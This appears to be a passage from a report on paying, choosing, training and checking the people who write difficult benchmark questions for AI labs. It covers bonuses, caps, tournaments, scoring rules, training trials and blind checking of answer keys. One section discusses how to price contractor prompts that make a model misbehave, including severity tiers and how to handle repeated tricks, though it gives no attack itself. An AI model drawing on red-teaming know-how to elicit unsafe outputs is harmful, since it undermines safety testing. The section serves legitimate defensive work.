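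Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found a task where more money did improve quality. They asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone accepted the job for 50 cents. The researchers then promised some workers an extra dollar whatever they did, and promised others the dollar only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. They told a control group nothing about a bonus. With either bonus, workers found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than the control group. Because not everyone earned the conditional bonus, the average cost per worker was $0.97, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional one.

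Ho and colleagues also told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee them the 50 cents. With no bonus on offer, these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those who had to guess the standard. People apparently treat even a flat fee as conditional on good enough work, because a buyer on Mechanical Turk can reject a job and damage the worker's record. In Ho and colleagues' model, a worker chooses the quality q that maximises

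p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q),

where p is the base fee, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of producing that quality. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses. This could explain why Mason and Watts saw no gain in quality. If the instructions make the standard clear, or the task is easy, a higher fee gives nobody a reason to exceed it.

These guesses can matter a good deal. In a second experiment, Ho and colleagues offered some workers the dollar for finding 5 mistakes, and others the dollar for finding 25% of the mistakes other workers found. The article had 20 mistakes, so the two targets were practically the same. But workers with the percentage target, who didn't know how many mistakes there were, found 1.9 more on average than those told to find 5. If a laboratory tells its writers the minimum it will accept, they may do no more than that.

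A bonus also has to be large enough to notice and realistic enough to pursue. Adding five cents to the 50-cent fee did little or nothing, while each extra dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) found little difference between most of its 14 payment schemes, which may be because its bonuses were only 3 cents on a 30-cent fee. When Ho and colleagues required workers to find every mistake that others had found, the bonus no longer produced a significant improvement. Some workers may have decided that it was out of reach, and a question writer could easily decide the same about a bonus that only one draft in fifty can win.

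Ho and colleagues then tried conditional bonuses on other tasks:

| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Did the bonus improve quality? |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per extra minute | Yes |
| Spotting differences between 20 pairs of images | Yes, 0.17 more correct pairs per extra minute | Yes |
| Transcribing handwriting | No | No significant effect overall |
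| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No | No |

The handwriting was easy enough that workers got 95% of it right without a bonus. The speech was harder, and workers without a bonus averaged only 75%, but a bonus didn't help those who couldn't make out a word. Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus helps only when extra effort can improve the work.

Extra effort probably helps with some parts of question writing more than others. Checking an answer key is like proofreading, because working through the answer again will often turn up a mistake. Finding an idea that defeats a current model may be more like understanding accented speech, which some people can do and others can't. A laboratory could test this with the method Ho and colleagues recommend, which is to pay a small group of writers a fixed rate, record how long each item takes, and compare the times with the results of expert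 checks. If the items that took longer were no better, a bonus would be unlikely to improve them.

All of these experiments used short tasks that paid a dollar or two at most, and none involved writing questions. The same is true of *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, a large experiment in which performance pay strongly increased the quantity of work and setting goals had no effect. A physicist who spends a week on one item for $1,000 may respond to pay quite differently from someone proofreading for 50 cents. Kaushik and colleagues did pay people to write questions, but only writers who had a model to fool could earn a bonus, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the task.

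### A contract with numbers

Suppose a writer can produce items in two ways. A careful item takes six hours, experts confirm it 85% of the time, and models fail it 60% of the time. A careless item takes one hour, experts confirm it 10% of the time, and models fail it 95% of the time, mostly because the answer key is wrong. Assume for now that the two results are independent, so the chance that experts confirm an item and models fail it is the product of the two rates.

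| | Careful item | Careless item |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Experts confirm it | 85% | 10% |
| Models fail it | 60% | 95% |
| Both | 51% | 9.5% |
| Hourly earnings at $300 per model failure | $30 | $285 |
| Hourly earnings with a $600 joint bonus | $51 | $57 |

Paying only for model failures makes careless work more than nine times as profitable as careful work. The joint bonus removes most of that advantage, but careless writers still earn $6 an hour more. A bigger bonus doesn't help, because it raises both writers' earnings in proportion. At $1,200, a careful writer earns $102 an hour and a careless one earns $114. Careless writers still earn more because they make six attempts in the time a careful writer needs for one.

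A cap on submissions removes that advantage. Let the laboratory accept at most five submissions a week from each writer, and suppose the writer can earn $40 an hour elsewhere. The weekly surplus, meaning the pay minus what the writer could have earned elsewhere in the same hours, is then

careful: 5 × (0.51 × $600 − 6 × $40) = $330

careless: 5 × (0.095 × $600 − 1 × $40) = $85.

Being careful is now clearly the better choice for the writer. The size of the bonus also starts to matter, because the writer has only a limited number of submissions with which to earn it. Being careful takes five extra hours, worth $200, and raises the chance of payment by 41.5 percentage points. To make this worthwhile, the bonus has to exceed $200 / 0.415, or about $482. A specialist who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere gives up $500 by being careful, and would need a bonus of more than about $1,205.

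The cap has to apply to submissions, not acceptances. A careless writer needs about 10.5 hours for each accepted item and a careful one about 11.8, so with a cap of five acceptances the careless writer would again earn more per hour. With no cap on either, as in Mercor's competition mathematics project, the buyer depends much more on good checking.

Even with a cap, the checkers have to be fairly good. If experts confirmed 20% of careless items instead of 10%, the careless writer's surplus would rise from $85 to $370 a week, more than the careful writer's $330. The two surpluses are equal when experts confirm about 18.6% of careless items.

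The independence assumption is also doubtful, because models nearly always "fail" an item with a wrong key. Suppose models fail 98% of the items that experts reject, while the overall failure rates stay at 60% and 95%. Rejected items then account for 14.7 points of the careful writer's 60%, leaving 45.3% of items that are both confirmed and hard. The same calculation leaves 6.8% for the careless writer. The $600 bonus is now worth $45.30 an hour to the careful writer and $40.80 to the careless one, so careful work earns more even without a cap. However, the careful writer's weekly surplus falls to $159. If the share of items passing both tests fell by another five or six points, careful writers would earn more elsewhere, so the laboratory will have to revisit the price as models improve.

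Weekly income varies widely around these averages. Under the original assumptions, a careful writer who submits five items in a 30-hour week has about a 3% chance of earning nothing and a 17.5% chance of earning $600 or less. Someone with rent to pay might reasonably prefer a steady $40 an hour.

Paying part of the money for any item that experts confirm can reward writers for submitting easy items. Suppose a confirmed item earns $180, and another $300 if the models also fail it. A careful item still earns $306 on average and a careless one only $46.50, so careful work pays better even without a cap. But a writer could spend 15 minutes copying out a variation on a textbook exercise, and experts would confirm it almost every time. Five of those a week would leave a surplus of about $850, far more than honest work on hard items would. A flat fee for time, like the $2,000 a month that Epoch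 AI offered, shares the risk without rewarding easy items, although the laboratory still has to make sure that the writer is working.

### Prizes and tournaments

A laboratory can also pay writers by rank, as Humanity's Last Exam did with its cash prizes for the 550 best questions. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *High-Effort Crowds*, explain why this can be cheaper than paying in proportion to a score. Suppose full effort costs a worker $10 and earns an average score of 10, while slightly less effort costs $9 and earns 9.9. The buyer must then pay at least $10 a point to make the extra $1 of effort worthwhile. At that rate, the buyer pays an average of $100 for $10 worth of effort. The buyer could subtract $90 from everyone's pay, but an unlucky worker who scored 0 would then owe $90, and few people would sign that contract.

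In a tournament, a small improvement can decide who wins, so the buyer doesn't have to pay for every point. In Zhang and Schoenebeck's model, a single prize for the winner is the cheapest way to encourage effort when workers are indifferent to risk, as long as the prize is large enough to make entering worthwhile. In one of their examples, an $80 prize would lead ten people to put in $10 of effort each, but each would have a one-in-ten chance of winning, worth $8, and so would lose $2 on average. Raising the prize would change how hard they worked, so Zhang and Schoenebeck instead divide a larger total equally among several top scorers. This makes entering worthwhile for everyone and keeps effort at the level the buyer wants.

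They compared the schemes by simulating 52 workers who each did 100 tasks, and estimated the workers' accuracy from two sets of crowdsourced labels. Paying by rank cost much less than paying in proportion to the score at almost every level of effort. But the simulated workers were labelling data, and all were equally able. Question writers differ greatly in ability, and one who expects to lose to a better writer may not try.

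Tournaments also encourage gambling. Suppose it takes a score of 13 to win and scores follow a bell curve. A steady writer whose scores average 10, with a standard deviation of 1, will reach 13 about once in 740 attempts. A writer who averages only 9 but has a standard deviation of 3 will reach it about once in 11. A question writer might gamble by choosing an unusual topic that reviewers will either love or reject. Zhang and Schoenebeck show that adding random noise to everyone's score can remove the advantage of gambling. But the noise also weakens the link between effort and reward, so the buyer has to pay more. In their simulations, rewarding more people also made gambling less attractive.

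Prizes may also affect who takes part. *Crowdsearch* (2023) describes models of contests in which the most skilled people choose the highest rewards, or in which only those above a certain quality enter. Either outcome would suit a laboratory, but both depend on writers judging their own ability realistically.

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence, although it concerns paying reviewers rather than writers. It describes an AI benchmark of 899 items across 261 subjects. Two reviewers judged each item separately, and the one whose review scored higher earned a bonus if that score also cleared a minimum. The minimum is meant to prevent either reviewer from earning a bonus when both make little effort. The organisers also audited 5–10% of approved items at random and penalised both reviewers if they found a flaw.

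Jin and colleagues had paid a flat rate for roughly the first 1,000 submissions. After the change, the share of items that reviewers revised or rejected rose from 41% to 58%, and the share of approved items that failed an audit fell from 8.7% to 3.4%. They point out that they didn't randomise the comparison, so the reviewers may have changed or improved over time. The bonus, audits and penalties also started at the same time, and the audits alone might have made people more careful.

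Jin and colleagues set the size of the bonus, B, by the rule B > ΔC / Δp, where ΔC is the extra cost of careful work and Δp is the smallest increase in the chance of winning that care could bring. The same calculation gave $482 for the writer with five submissions a week. The minimum score would be just as useful in a contest for writers, since a laboratory that promises a prize for the best item of the week shouldn't have to pay it when all the items are bad.

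### Asking writers to forecast their results

Writers often know things about their items that nobody else does, such as whether they worked out the answer twice or guessed it. A laboratory can get some of this knowledge by asking writers to estimate the probability that an item will both stump the models and pass expert review.

To get an honest answer, the laboratory can pay according to a *proper scoring rule*. A scoring rule gives a forecast a score once the result is known. It is proper if forecasters can expect the best score by reporting the probability they really believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. A common example is the Brier score,

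(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the item passes and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the writer really believes that the probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The writer can't change the last term by choosing a different forecast, and the first term is smallest when p = q. The difference between p and o has to be squared because, if the laboratory scored the absolute difference instead, a writer who believed an item had a 51% chance would do best by forecasting 100%.

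Suppose the laboratory pays $20 × (1 − Brier score) for each forecast. A careful writer with a 51% chance of success can expect $15.00 for reporting that chance honestly and $11.96 for claiming 90%. But a careless writer with a 9.5% chance can expect $18.28 for an honest forecast, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict. Someone who submits gibberish and forecasts 0% will collect the full $20.

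If a strictly proper rule never takes money away from writers, they can earn money by submitting items they are sure will fail. Forecasting 0% on such an item has to pay strictly more than any other forecast, and the other forecasts can't pay less than nothing, so a correct forecast of 0% must pay something. The laboratory should therefore keep the reward for forecasts small compared with the reward for good items, and limit the number of submissions.

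Forecasts can also affect the review, which gives writers a reason to exaggerate. Claiming 90% instead of 51% costs the careful writer about $3 in forecast pay. If checkers are swayed by the higher forecast and the chance of a $600 bonus rises by one percentage point, the writer gains $6 on average. Checkers shouldn't see the forecasts, and a low forecast shouldn't lead to a stricter review. The laboratory can still use forecasts after settling the payment, for example to find consistently overconfident writers or to decide which accepted items to examine again.

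Vendors often prefer to pay a bonus only above some threshold, but that can make honest forecasts unprofitable. Suppose a forecast earns $20 only when its Brier score is below 0.1. A writer who honestly forecasts 51% will score either 0.24 or 0.26 and earn nothing, while one who believes 51% but reports 90% has a 51% chance of earning the $20. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in schemes that score people against each other's answers, and the solution it examines also works for forecasts. The laboratory turns the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so a Brier score of 0.24 would give a 76% chance of winning the $20. Because the prize is fixed, the writer does best by maximising the chance of winning it, and an honest forecast does that. However, luck plays a larger part in what people earn. Zhang and colleagues reduce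 its effect by dividing the work into groups and running a separate lottery for each.

The closest experimental evidence comes from labelling. Shaw, Horton and Chen found that workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting how others would answer the same questions. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers under each of the two best schemes averaged almost half a correct answer more than the control group's 2.08. Thinking about how others would answer may have made workers look at the question again. Asking writers to forecast how experts will judge their items could have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

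### Paying for prompts that elicit misbehaviour

When a laboratory pays contractors for prompts that make a model misbehave, it has to decide how much to pay for each violation. It can pay more for severe violations and less for ones it has already seen.

Writers need to know what each level of severity pays before they start, just as Epoch AI shared its difficulty criteria in advance. Suppose a minor violation earns $50, a serious one $200 and the most dangerous kind $1,000. Most writers will aim for the $1,000. That makes sense if the laboratory mainly worries about disasters, but the laboratory will learn little about the small failures that users meet every day. Large gaps between the rates also lead to arguments, since a writer has $800 at stake when a reviewer decides between the top two categories.

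Some violations are flukes, so the laboratory can run each prompt 20 times and pay in proportion to how often the violation occurs. A $200 violation that occurs in 5 of the runs would earn the writer $50. For the most dangerous category, the laboratory might pay the full fee for a single violation, because even a rare failure matters when millions of people use the model.

Duplicates can be a bigger expense. A writer who finds one trick that works can apply it to 50 topics in an afternoon, and at $200 per prompt the laboratory would pay $10,000 for a single discovery. Software can catch some copies. Jin and colleagues, whose benchmark consists of ordinary test questions, accept a new item only if its cosine similarity to every existing one is below 0.8. (Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of two texts, and a value near 1 means they are very alike.) A similar check on prompts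 would catch close rewordings but could easily miss the same trick applied to a different subject, so someone has to group the prompts by the trick they use.

The laboratory could then halve the fee each time the same trick appears, paying $200 for the first prompt, $100 for the second and $50 for the third. The total for that trick would stay below $400 however many variations arrived. The first few are worth buying because they show how widely the trick works, but the fiftieth adds almost nothing.

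Halving is harsh on a writer who spends days finding a trick that someone else submitted the day before. The laboratory can pay a reasonable fixed fee for an independent rediscovery, because rediscovery is useful evidence that the weakness is easy to find. It can also give writers an up-to-date list of the tricks it already knows, so that fewer people waste time on them.

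## Choosing, training and coaching writers

A bonus can motivate writers to work harder, but some people can't write a difficult item however hard they try, and others misunderstand what the laboratory wants. Careful selection might solve the first problem and training the second.

### A randomised trial

*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of getting difficult questions. Mechanical Turk workers were randomly assigned to four groups, and each group wrote about 1,500 multiple-choice questions on short passages. One group received only written instructions. A second group also had to explain, in one to three sentences, how to reach each answer and what made the question challenging. The last two groups went through several rounds of training and selection. Experts graded one group's practice questions, and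 fellow workers did most of the grading for the other.

Training began with a tutorial in which workers compared pairs of questions and picked the one that was less ambiguous, harder or more creative, or that had more tempting wrong options. They then wrote four questions for three experts to grade. The top 60% moved on to three small rounds of paid writing. After each round the researchers sent feedback and kept the top 80%. Of the 150 people who finished the tutorial, 20% reached the final round, and only questions from that round counted in the comparison.

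Graders recorded whether a question had one clear answer, how closely someone would need to read the passage, how creative the question was and whether the wrong options were distracting. The feedback compared each writer's scores with the average and listed their best and worst questions, along with any that graders had found ambiguous.

The researchers then compared people's accuracy with that of two models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, on a sample of 500 questions from each group. The gaps below cover only the questions on which everyone whose vote set the answer key agreed:

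| Group | Cost per question | Unanimous questions out of 500 | Human lead over RoBERTa | Human lead over UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | $1.75 | 340 | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Written explanations | $2.00 | 307 | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Feedback from other workers | $5.00 | 277 | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Feedback from experts | $3.76 | 271 | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

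Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap between people and models. The $3.76 includes the cost of practice questions that the researchers threw away, and counting the experts' time raises it to $4.23.

However, trained writers produced fewer questions that everyone agreed on. When the sample includes questions with some disagreement, the lead over RoBERTa is 12.2 points for the expert group and 8.7 for the untrained group, and the lead over UnifiedQA is slightly smaller for the expert group. Writers who aim for difficulty seem to produce more disputable questions too, so trained writers' questions still need checking.

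The trial also tested selection and feedback as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. The package included bonuses totaling $23.50 for passing the tutorial and all three rounds. No group received a bonus for each hard question, so the trial doesn't show whether training would beat a well-designed joint bonus.

### Why explanations and crowd feedback did worse

Asking for explanations failed mainly because many workers submitted boilerplate instead of writing their own. Nangia and colleagues found that 48 explanations in a sample of 100 were copies or near-copies of others. A typical one was "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". Workers earned an extra 25 cents per question for the explanation, but nothing more for a good one. The explanations that weren't copied were often thoughtful, so a laboratory that reads them and turns away people who submit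 boilerplate might get better results from asking for explanations.

Feedback from other workers was based on unreliable grades. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between graders, was 0.65 for experts and 0.33 for workers, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is what chance would produce. When grades are wrong, the project keeps the wrong writers and they learn the wrong lessons. In the group graded mostly by workers, difficulty rose most after the first round, the only one of the three that experts had graded.

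Worker grading also cost more than writing. Five people graded each practice question for 50 cents apiece, a total of $2.50, while writing the question cost $1.75.

Both models in the trial are long outdated, and current ones would probably answer nearly all of these questions, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence of how much training would help now. The findings about people should hold up better. Writers still have little reason to explain their work properly if nobody reads it, and the advantage of expert graders has probably grown as questions have become harder. It is less clear that the training would carry over, because it taught non-specialists to write tempting wrong answers about a passage in front of them, while a physicist writing for an AI lab today has to find an idea that the model can't handle.

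### Telling writers what to try

Experts can also study what writers produce and suggest what to try next. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with the task that Nie and colleagues used, writing statements to fit each verdict about a short text. One group worked without guidance for five weekly rounds. For a second group, linguists examined each round's statements for patterns that a model could exploit. The linguists banned words that gave away the verdict and offered an optional challenge with each task, such as using none of the text's main words. Writers earned $0.05 to $0.10 for each challenge they attempted. A third group had all this and could also chat with the linguists on Slack.

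By the end, a model trained on an older dataset scored 87% on the first group's statements, 82% on the second's and 84% on the third's. Part of this difference was already there in the first round, before the linguists had set any challenges, when the scores were 84%, 82% and 86%. The guidance made it harder for a model to guess the verdict without reading the text, but it didn't produce better training data for other tests.

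The challenge bonuses raised the cost of each item by only 4%, but writers attempted fewer than 30% of the challenges, and more than half of those surveyed said they would have done more for higher pay. Parrish and colleagues recommend bonuses of at least 15% of the base rate. Most of the added expense was the linguists' time, 10 to 12 hours a week at $40 an hour. This brought the increase in cost per item to 31%, or 58% with the chat, which had no measurable benefit.

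Writers earn this kind of bonus for trying something that an expert thinks the dataset lacks, rather than for questions the model gets wrong. It could help a laboratory whose writers keep producing the same sort of question, although someone has to check that they really tried.

Writers can also work out good strategies for themselves. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing their 100 questions for the Dynabench competition. All three had postgraduate training in linguistics or language processing. Working alone, they fooled the model with none of their questions in the first session, then with 44%, 50% and 61% in the next three. They recommend practice runs before the real work and a shared list of successful strategies.

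Working together was more enjoyable but less efficient. A successful question took 26 person-minutes when people worked alone, 46 in pairs and 74 in threes. Each arrangement produced a success about every 23 to 26 minutes of clock time, so the extra people added very little. With only three people and 45 successes, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that writers should draft alone and meet to compare ideas.

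### Feedback through a vendor

Laboratories often can't talk to their writers directly and have to pass messages through a vendor's staff. The IBM study *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of writers for about a year. Both groups wrote conversations meant to be difficult for a chatbot that answers from a set of documents, and corrected the chatbot's replies. Seven writers worked inside IBM and could message the researchers and get a quick reply. Another 40 worked for an outside company, and a representative decided how to pass feedback on to them.

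In a pilot, the two groups' work was similar. The inside group's conversations needed an average of 1.5 corrections, and the outside group's needed 1.1. After the researchers gave feedback, the averages were 7.0 and 3.0, although the inside group's conversations were also nearly twice as long. Reviewers later accepted 87% of the inside group's conversations and 69% of the outside group's. The vendor had already rejected 309 of the 800 conversations its writers submitted, so about 42% of their work would have passed both stages.

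The groups started close together and then diverged, which fits the idea that direct feedback helped. But the study wasn't a controlled experiment, and the groups differed in other ways. The inside writers had more experience and earned an hourly wage, while the outside writers were paid only for accepted conversations and spent about half as long on each. The inside writers also did the reviewing, so they may have favoured their own group's style.

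A laboratory that has to work through a vendor can still let a few writers contact it directly, which may also help the many who can't. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the inside writers' questions exposed the same confusions that later spoiled the outside group's work, and they used them to improve the instructions for everyone.

### Choosing expert writers

Recent projects hire people with much stronger credentials. For *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), vendors checked applicants' employment history, tested their skills and interviewed them, sometimes with an AI interviewer. The experts averaged about ten years in their professions. This shows that they know their field, but not that they can write a clear question about it.

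*Xpertbench* (2026) gives applicants an examination in their subject, then a trial task under the project's real instructions. A senior specialist reviews their work on the task. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of video-editing tasks, similarly screened about 50 candidates with a portfolio review, a short interview and an exercise, and accepted 20. The recruits then practised turning vague criteria such as "good pacing" into requirements that someone could check against the video.

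The people who write the most questions may not write the hardest ones. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paid mathematicians and students $36 to $3,623 for each accepted problem, depending on which models failed to solve it. The five people who submitted the most were all students, and they supplied 434 problems, largely for the easiest tier. The five who earned the most, none of whom were in the first group, were mainly faculty members writing for the hardest tier, and they made $68,000 in total.

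A timed exam might have selected the wrong writers for that hardest tier. When Son and colleagues gave five teams four and a half hours to solve 79 of the problems, undergraduates with olympiad experience beat researchers with doctorates. The teams hadn't written the problems, but the result suggests that solving problems quickly and writing research-level ones are different skills.

Even vetted experts often write items that don't make the final set. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming benchmark from Toptal, a marketplace for freelance specialists. Thirty-nine engineers worked on tasks, but the final 100 tasks came from 17 of them.

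Toptal's engineers first submitted a short draft of the task and a grading plan, and could build the task only after a reviewer had approved the draft. This saves writers from spending days on an idea the buyer would reject. The instructions also specified which kinds of difficulty counted. For example, a task could be hard because it involved several parts of a program or a real trade-off, but not because it depended on a fact that appeared nowhere in the code.

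These recent projects describe how they chose and trained writers but don't compare them with writers who skipped the process. *HeQ* (2025), which presents a Hebrew reading-comprehension dataset, also lacks this comparison. It reports that most writers improved significantly after several rounds of personal feedback, but some of them would probably have improved with practice anyway.

### Designing the trial and the feedback

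A good trial task is a small piece of the real job. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) paid applicants $30 for a trial of about two hours, in which they studied an annotated example and wrote ten questions about a new passage. The researchers then judged whether the answer keys were right, the questions were clear, and answering them took more than a few sentences of the passage. Paying for the trial makes it more attractive to good applicants who have other work, but a trial can't guarantee that the person who passes it will be the one who does the job.

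One short trial does not reliably separate good writers from weak ones. Suppose good writers produce a hard, sound item half the time and weak writers a fifth of the time, and the laboratory hires anyone who produces at least two such items in a four-item trial. It would turn away 31% of the good writers and hire 18% of the weak ones. With ten items and a pass mark of four, those figures fall to 17% and 12%. Since few specialists will write ten difficult items as an audition, it makes sense to keep selecting writers during their first weeks of paid work.

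The grading rubric should score soundness and difficulty separately. Pang and colleagues paid a $1.20 bonus for each question that both had a confirmed answer and was answered wrongly by most people who had only 45 seconds with the passage. On average, 42% of questions earned the bonus. Writers were dropped only if fewer than 40% of their questions earned it and fewer than 75% were sound. This rule protected careful writers whose questions were too easy, since they could still improve with feedback. Only two of the 22 writers were dropped.

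How many people to keep depends partly on how much the laboratory has already filtered them. Roit, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation*, trained workers who had already done reasonably well in an open round, and still kept only about a third. The projects with the clearest figures varied widely:

| Project | Entered the trial or training | Kept | Share kept |
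|---|---|---|---|
| Nangia and colleagues | 150 | about 30 | 20% |
| Roit and colleagues | 30 | 11 | 37% |
| *AgenticVBench* | about 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Pang and colleagues | 37 | 22 | 59% |
| Parrish and colleagues | 155 | 121 | 78% |

Pang and colleagues had already chosen those 37 from 169 applicants, so in the end they hired 13% of all applicants. Stricter selection raises the average standard, but it also means the whole dataset draws on fewer people's ideas.

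Feedback should come from someone who could have written the item. Roit and colleagues had workers write questions and answers about the verbs in a sentence, and gave each worker about two hours of paid training and half an hour of a trainer's time. Their dataset captured 96% of the information that experts identified, compared with 71% for an earlier dataset, at nearly the same cost. But two people also wrote questions for each verb and a third combined them, so the improvement can't be attributed to training alone.

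Live teaching can help when the rules are complicated. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) required people who wrote grading criteria to score 90% on a quiz and attend two 45-minute sessions with time for questions. Reviewers then audited 10% of the writers' work and returned it with comments.

### When training pays for itself

In Nangia and colleagues' trial, a final-round question cost $1.75 whether or not its writer had been trained, so training could be worth its cost only if it improved the questions. Training added about $3,180 to the cost of the expert group's 1,580 questions, or about $3,920 including the experts' time.

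Suppose a useful question is one that RoBERTa gets wrong and whose answer key had unanimous support. In the samples of 500, untrained writers produced about 27 of these and trained writers about 40, or 47% more. If training costs F, it pays for itself after

N = F / ((c + v)(R − 1))

questions, where c is the cost of writing a question, v is the cost of checking it, and R is the number of useful questions from trained writers divided by the number from untrained ones. (Untrained writers would have to write RN questions to match N from trained writers.) Here R is 1.47. Ignoring the cost of checking, training breaks even after about 4,700 questions. If ten people check every question, as they did for the samples, checking adds $3.75 and the figure falls to about 1,500.

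The answer depends heavily on what counts as useful:

| Useful question | R | Break-even, writing cost only | Break-even with ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa fails, key unanimous | 1.47 | 4,700 | 1,500 |
| UnifiedQA fails, key unanimous | 1.57 | 3,900 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa fails, at least four in five agree | 1.26 | 8,700 | 2,800 |
| UnifiedQA fails, at least four in five agree | 1.04 | 57,000 | 18,000 |

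Each value of R comes from fewer than 60 useful questions per group, so chance could easily have changed it. But in every row, training pays for itself much sooner when checking is expensive, because trained writers waste less of the checkers' time.

Specialist items are expensive to write and check. Suppose a laboratory spends $20,000 training 20 specialists for ten hours each at $100 an hour. If a draft costs $500 to write and $200 to check, and training raises the share of useful drafts from 40% to 50%, the laboratory recovers the training cost after about 115 drafts. That is about six drafts per specialist if all 20 stay, or 23 if only five do.

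## Checking items with experts, known answers and audits

Even well-trained writers will supply some wrong answer keys, and a joint bonus depends on checkers catching nearly all of them. The most direct way to catch them is *blind solving*, in which an expert answers the question without seeing the writer's key and the laboratory compares the two answers.

### The order of checks

The expert should get the same question and attached material as the models. They write down an answer, the main steps, and any wording that can be read in more than one way. Someone opens the key only after the expert has finished. If the answers match, the laboratory accepts the item. If they differ, the writer and the expert exchange solutions, and each names the first step in the other's work that they reject. If they still disagree, a third expert decides. Someone then repairs or drops the item. Some months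 later, an auditor solves a random sample of the accepted items again.

Suppose writers submit 1,000 multiple-choice items with five options each, and 100 have wrong keys. Experts get the right answer 80% of the time and otherwise pick one of the four wrong options at random. An expert will then match a wrong key only 5% of the time. A second expert solves every item on which the first one disagreed with the key:

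| | Sound items | Wrong-key items |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 900 | 100 |
| First expert matches the key | 720 | 5 |
| Second expert matches the key | 144 | 5 |
| Neither matches the key | 36 | 90 |

About 1% of the accepted items now have wrong keys, down from 10%. A laboratory that dropped every item after the first mismatch would lose 180 sound items to remove 95 ones with wrong keys, and the lost items would probably include many of the hardest. The most useful signal is two experts agreeing on an answer that differs from the key, which happens with about 65 wrong-key items and only 9 sound ones. Real experts do worse than this because a tricky question can mislead both in the same way.

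A repaired item has to go through the model-failure test again. Once someone corrects the key of the June meeting item to 5 June, the models solve it, so the writer shouldn't get a difficulty bonus.

The laboratory should also keep the models' old answers in case they need regrading. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two repairs made in January 2026 to problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. One problem had a faulty grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade the stored answers. The other had an error in its statement, so Epoch AI had to run the better models again, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. Epoch AI also fixed the wording of a public sample problem, to which several models had given an answer that was correct for the problem as worded but didn't match the key.

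### Why the checker shouldn't see the key

A laboratory may send the checker the key and the writer's reasoning to save time, since reading a solution is much quicker than producing one. However, a checker who sees them tends to check the steps on the page and can easily miss a case that the writer left out. The checker also has a reason to agree, because objecting means writing an explanation and perhaps arguing about it, while agreeing finishes the job. If a checker who saw the key caught only 40% of the wrong keys in the example above, more than 6% of the accepted items would still be wrong.

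The evidence for this tendency is indirect. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) observes that experts often have to work through a long AI-written solution themselves before they can spot its errors. A writer's rationale presents the same difficulty. A laboratory could test the tendency directly by putting wrong keys on 50 items, showing the keys to half of its checkers, and counting how many errors each group finds.

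An independent answer can reveal errors that experts missed in their own solutions. For *TheoPhysEval*, a recent physics benchmark, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, many of whom had adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers. The researchers at first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. They then consulted the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

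Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. The problem it missed asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution involves some play on the wording. Chandra and colleagues didn't filter out problems that models could solve. If they had used Astra to do so before correcting the answer keys, they would have kept only that problem and several with wrong keys.

After the final runs, an automated analysis of the models' answers also revealed two prompts that didn't fully specify which conventions to use. The answer key now allows for the conventions the models used.

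This kind of checking misses a wrong answer key when the model makes the same mistake. The specialists also reconsidered their work after a very capable model disagreed with them, and people can defer to a model as easily as to a colleague. Deference is less of a worry here than it would be in law or history, because the specialists could redo a calculation with a definite numerical answer.

### Models as blind solvers

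Astra's attempts at all 50 problems, with web search, cost $116, or about $2.33 per problem. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. At that price per problem, it makes sense to have a strong model attempt every item several times before paying an expert to review it.

However, if items have already passed a model-failure test, a disagreement with the key adds no information, because the models disagreed with the key on all of them. It is more informative if different models give the same alternative answer. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63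 had wrong keys, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases.

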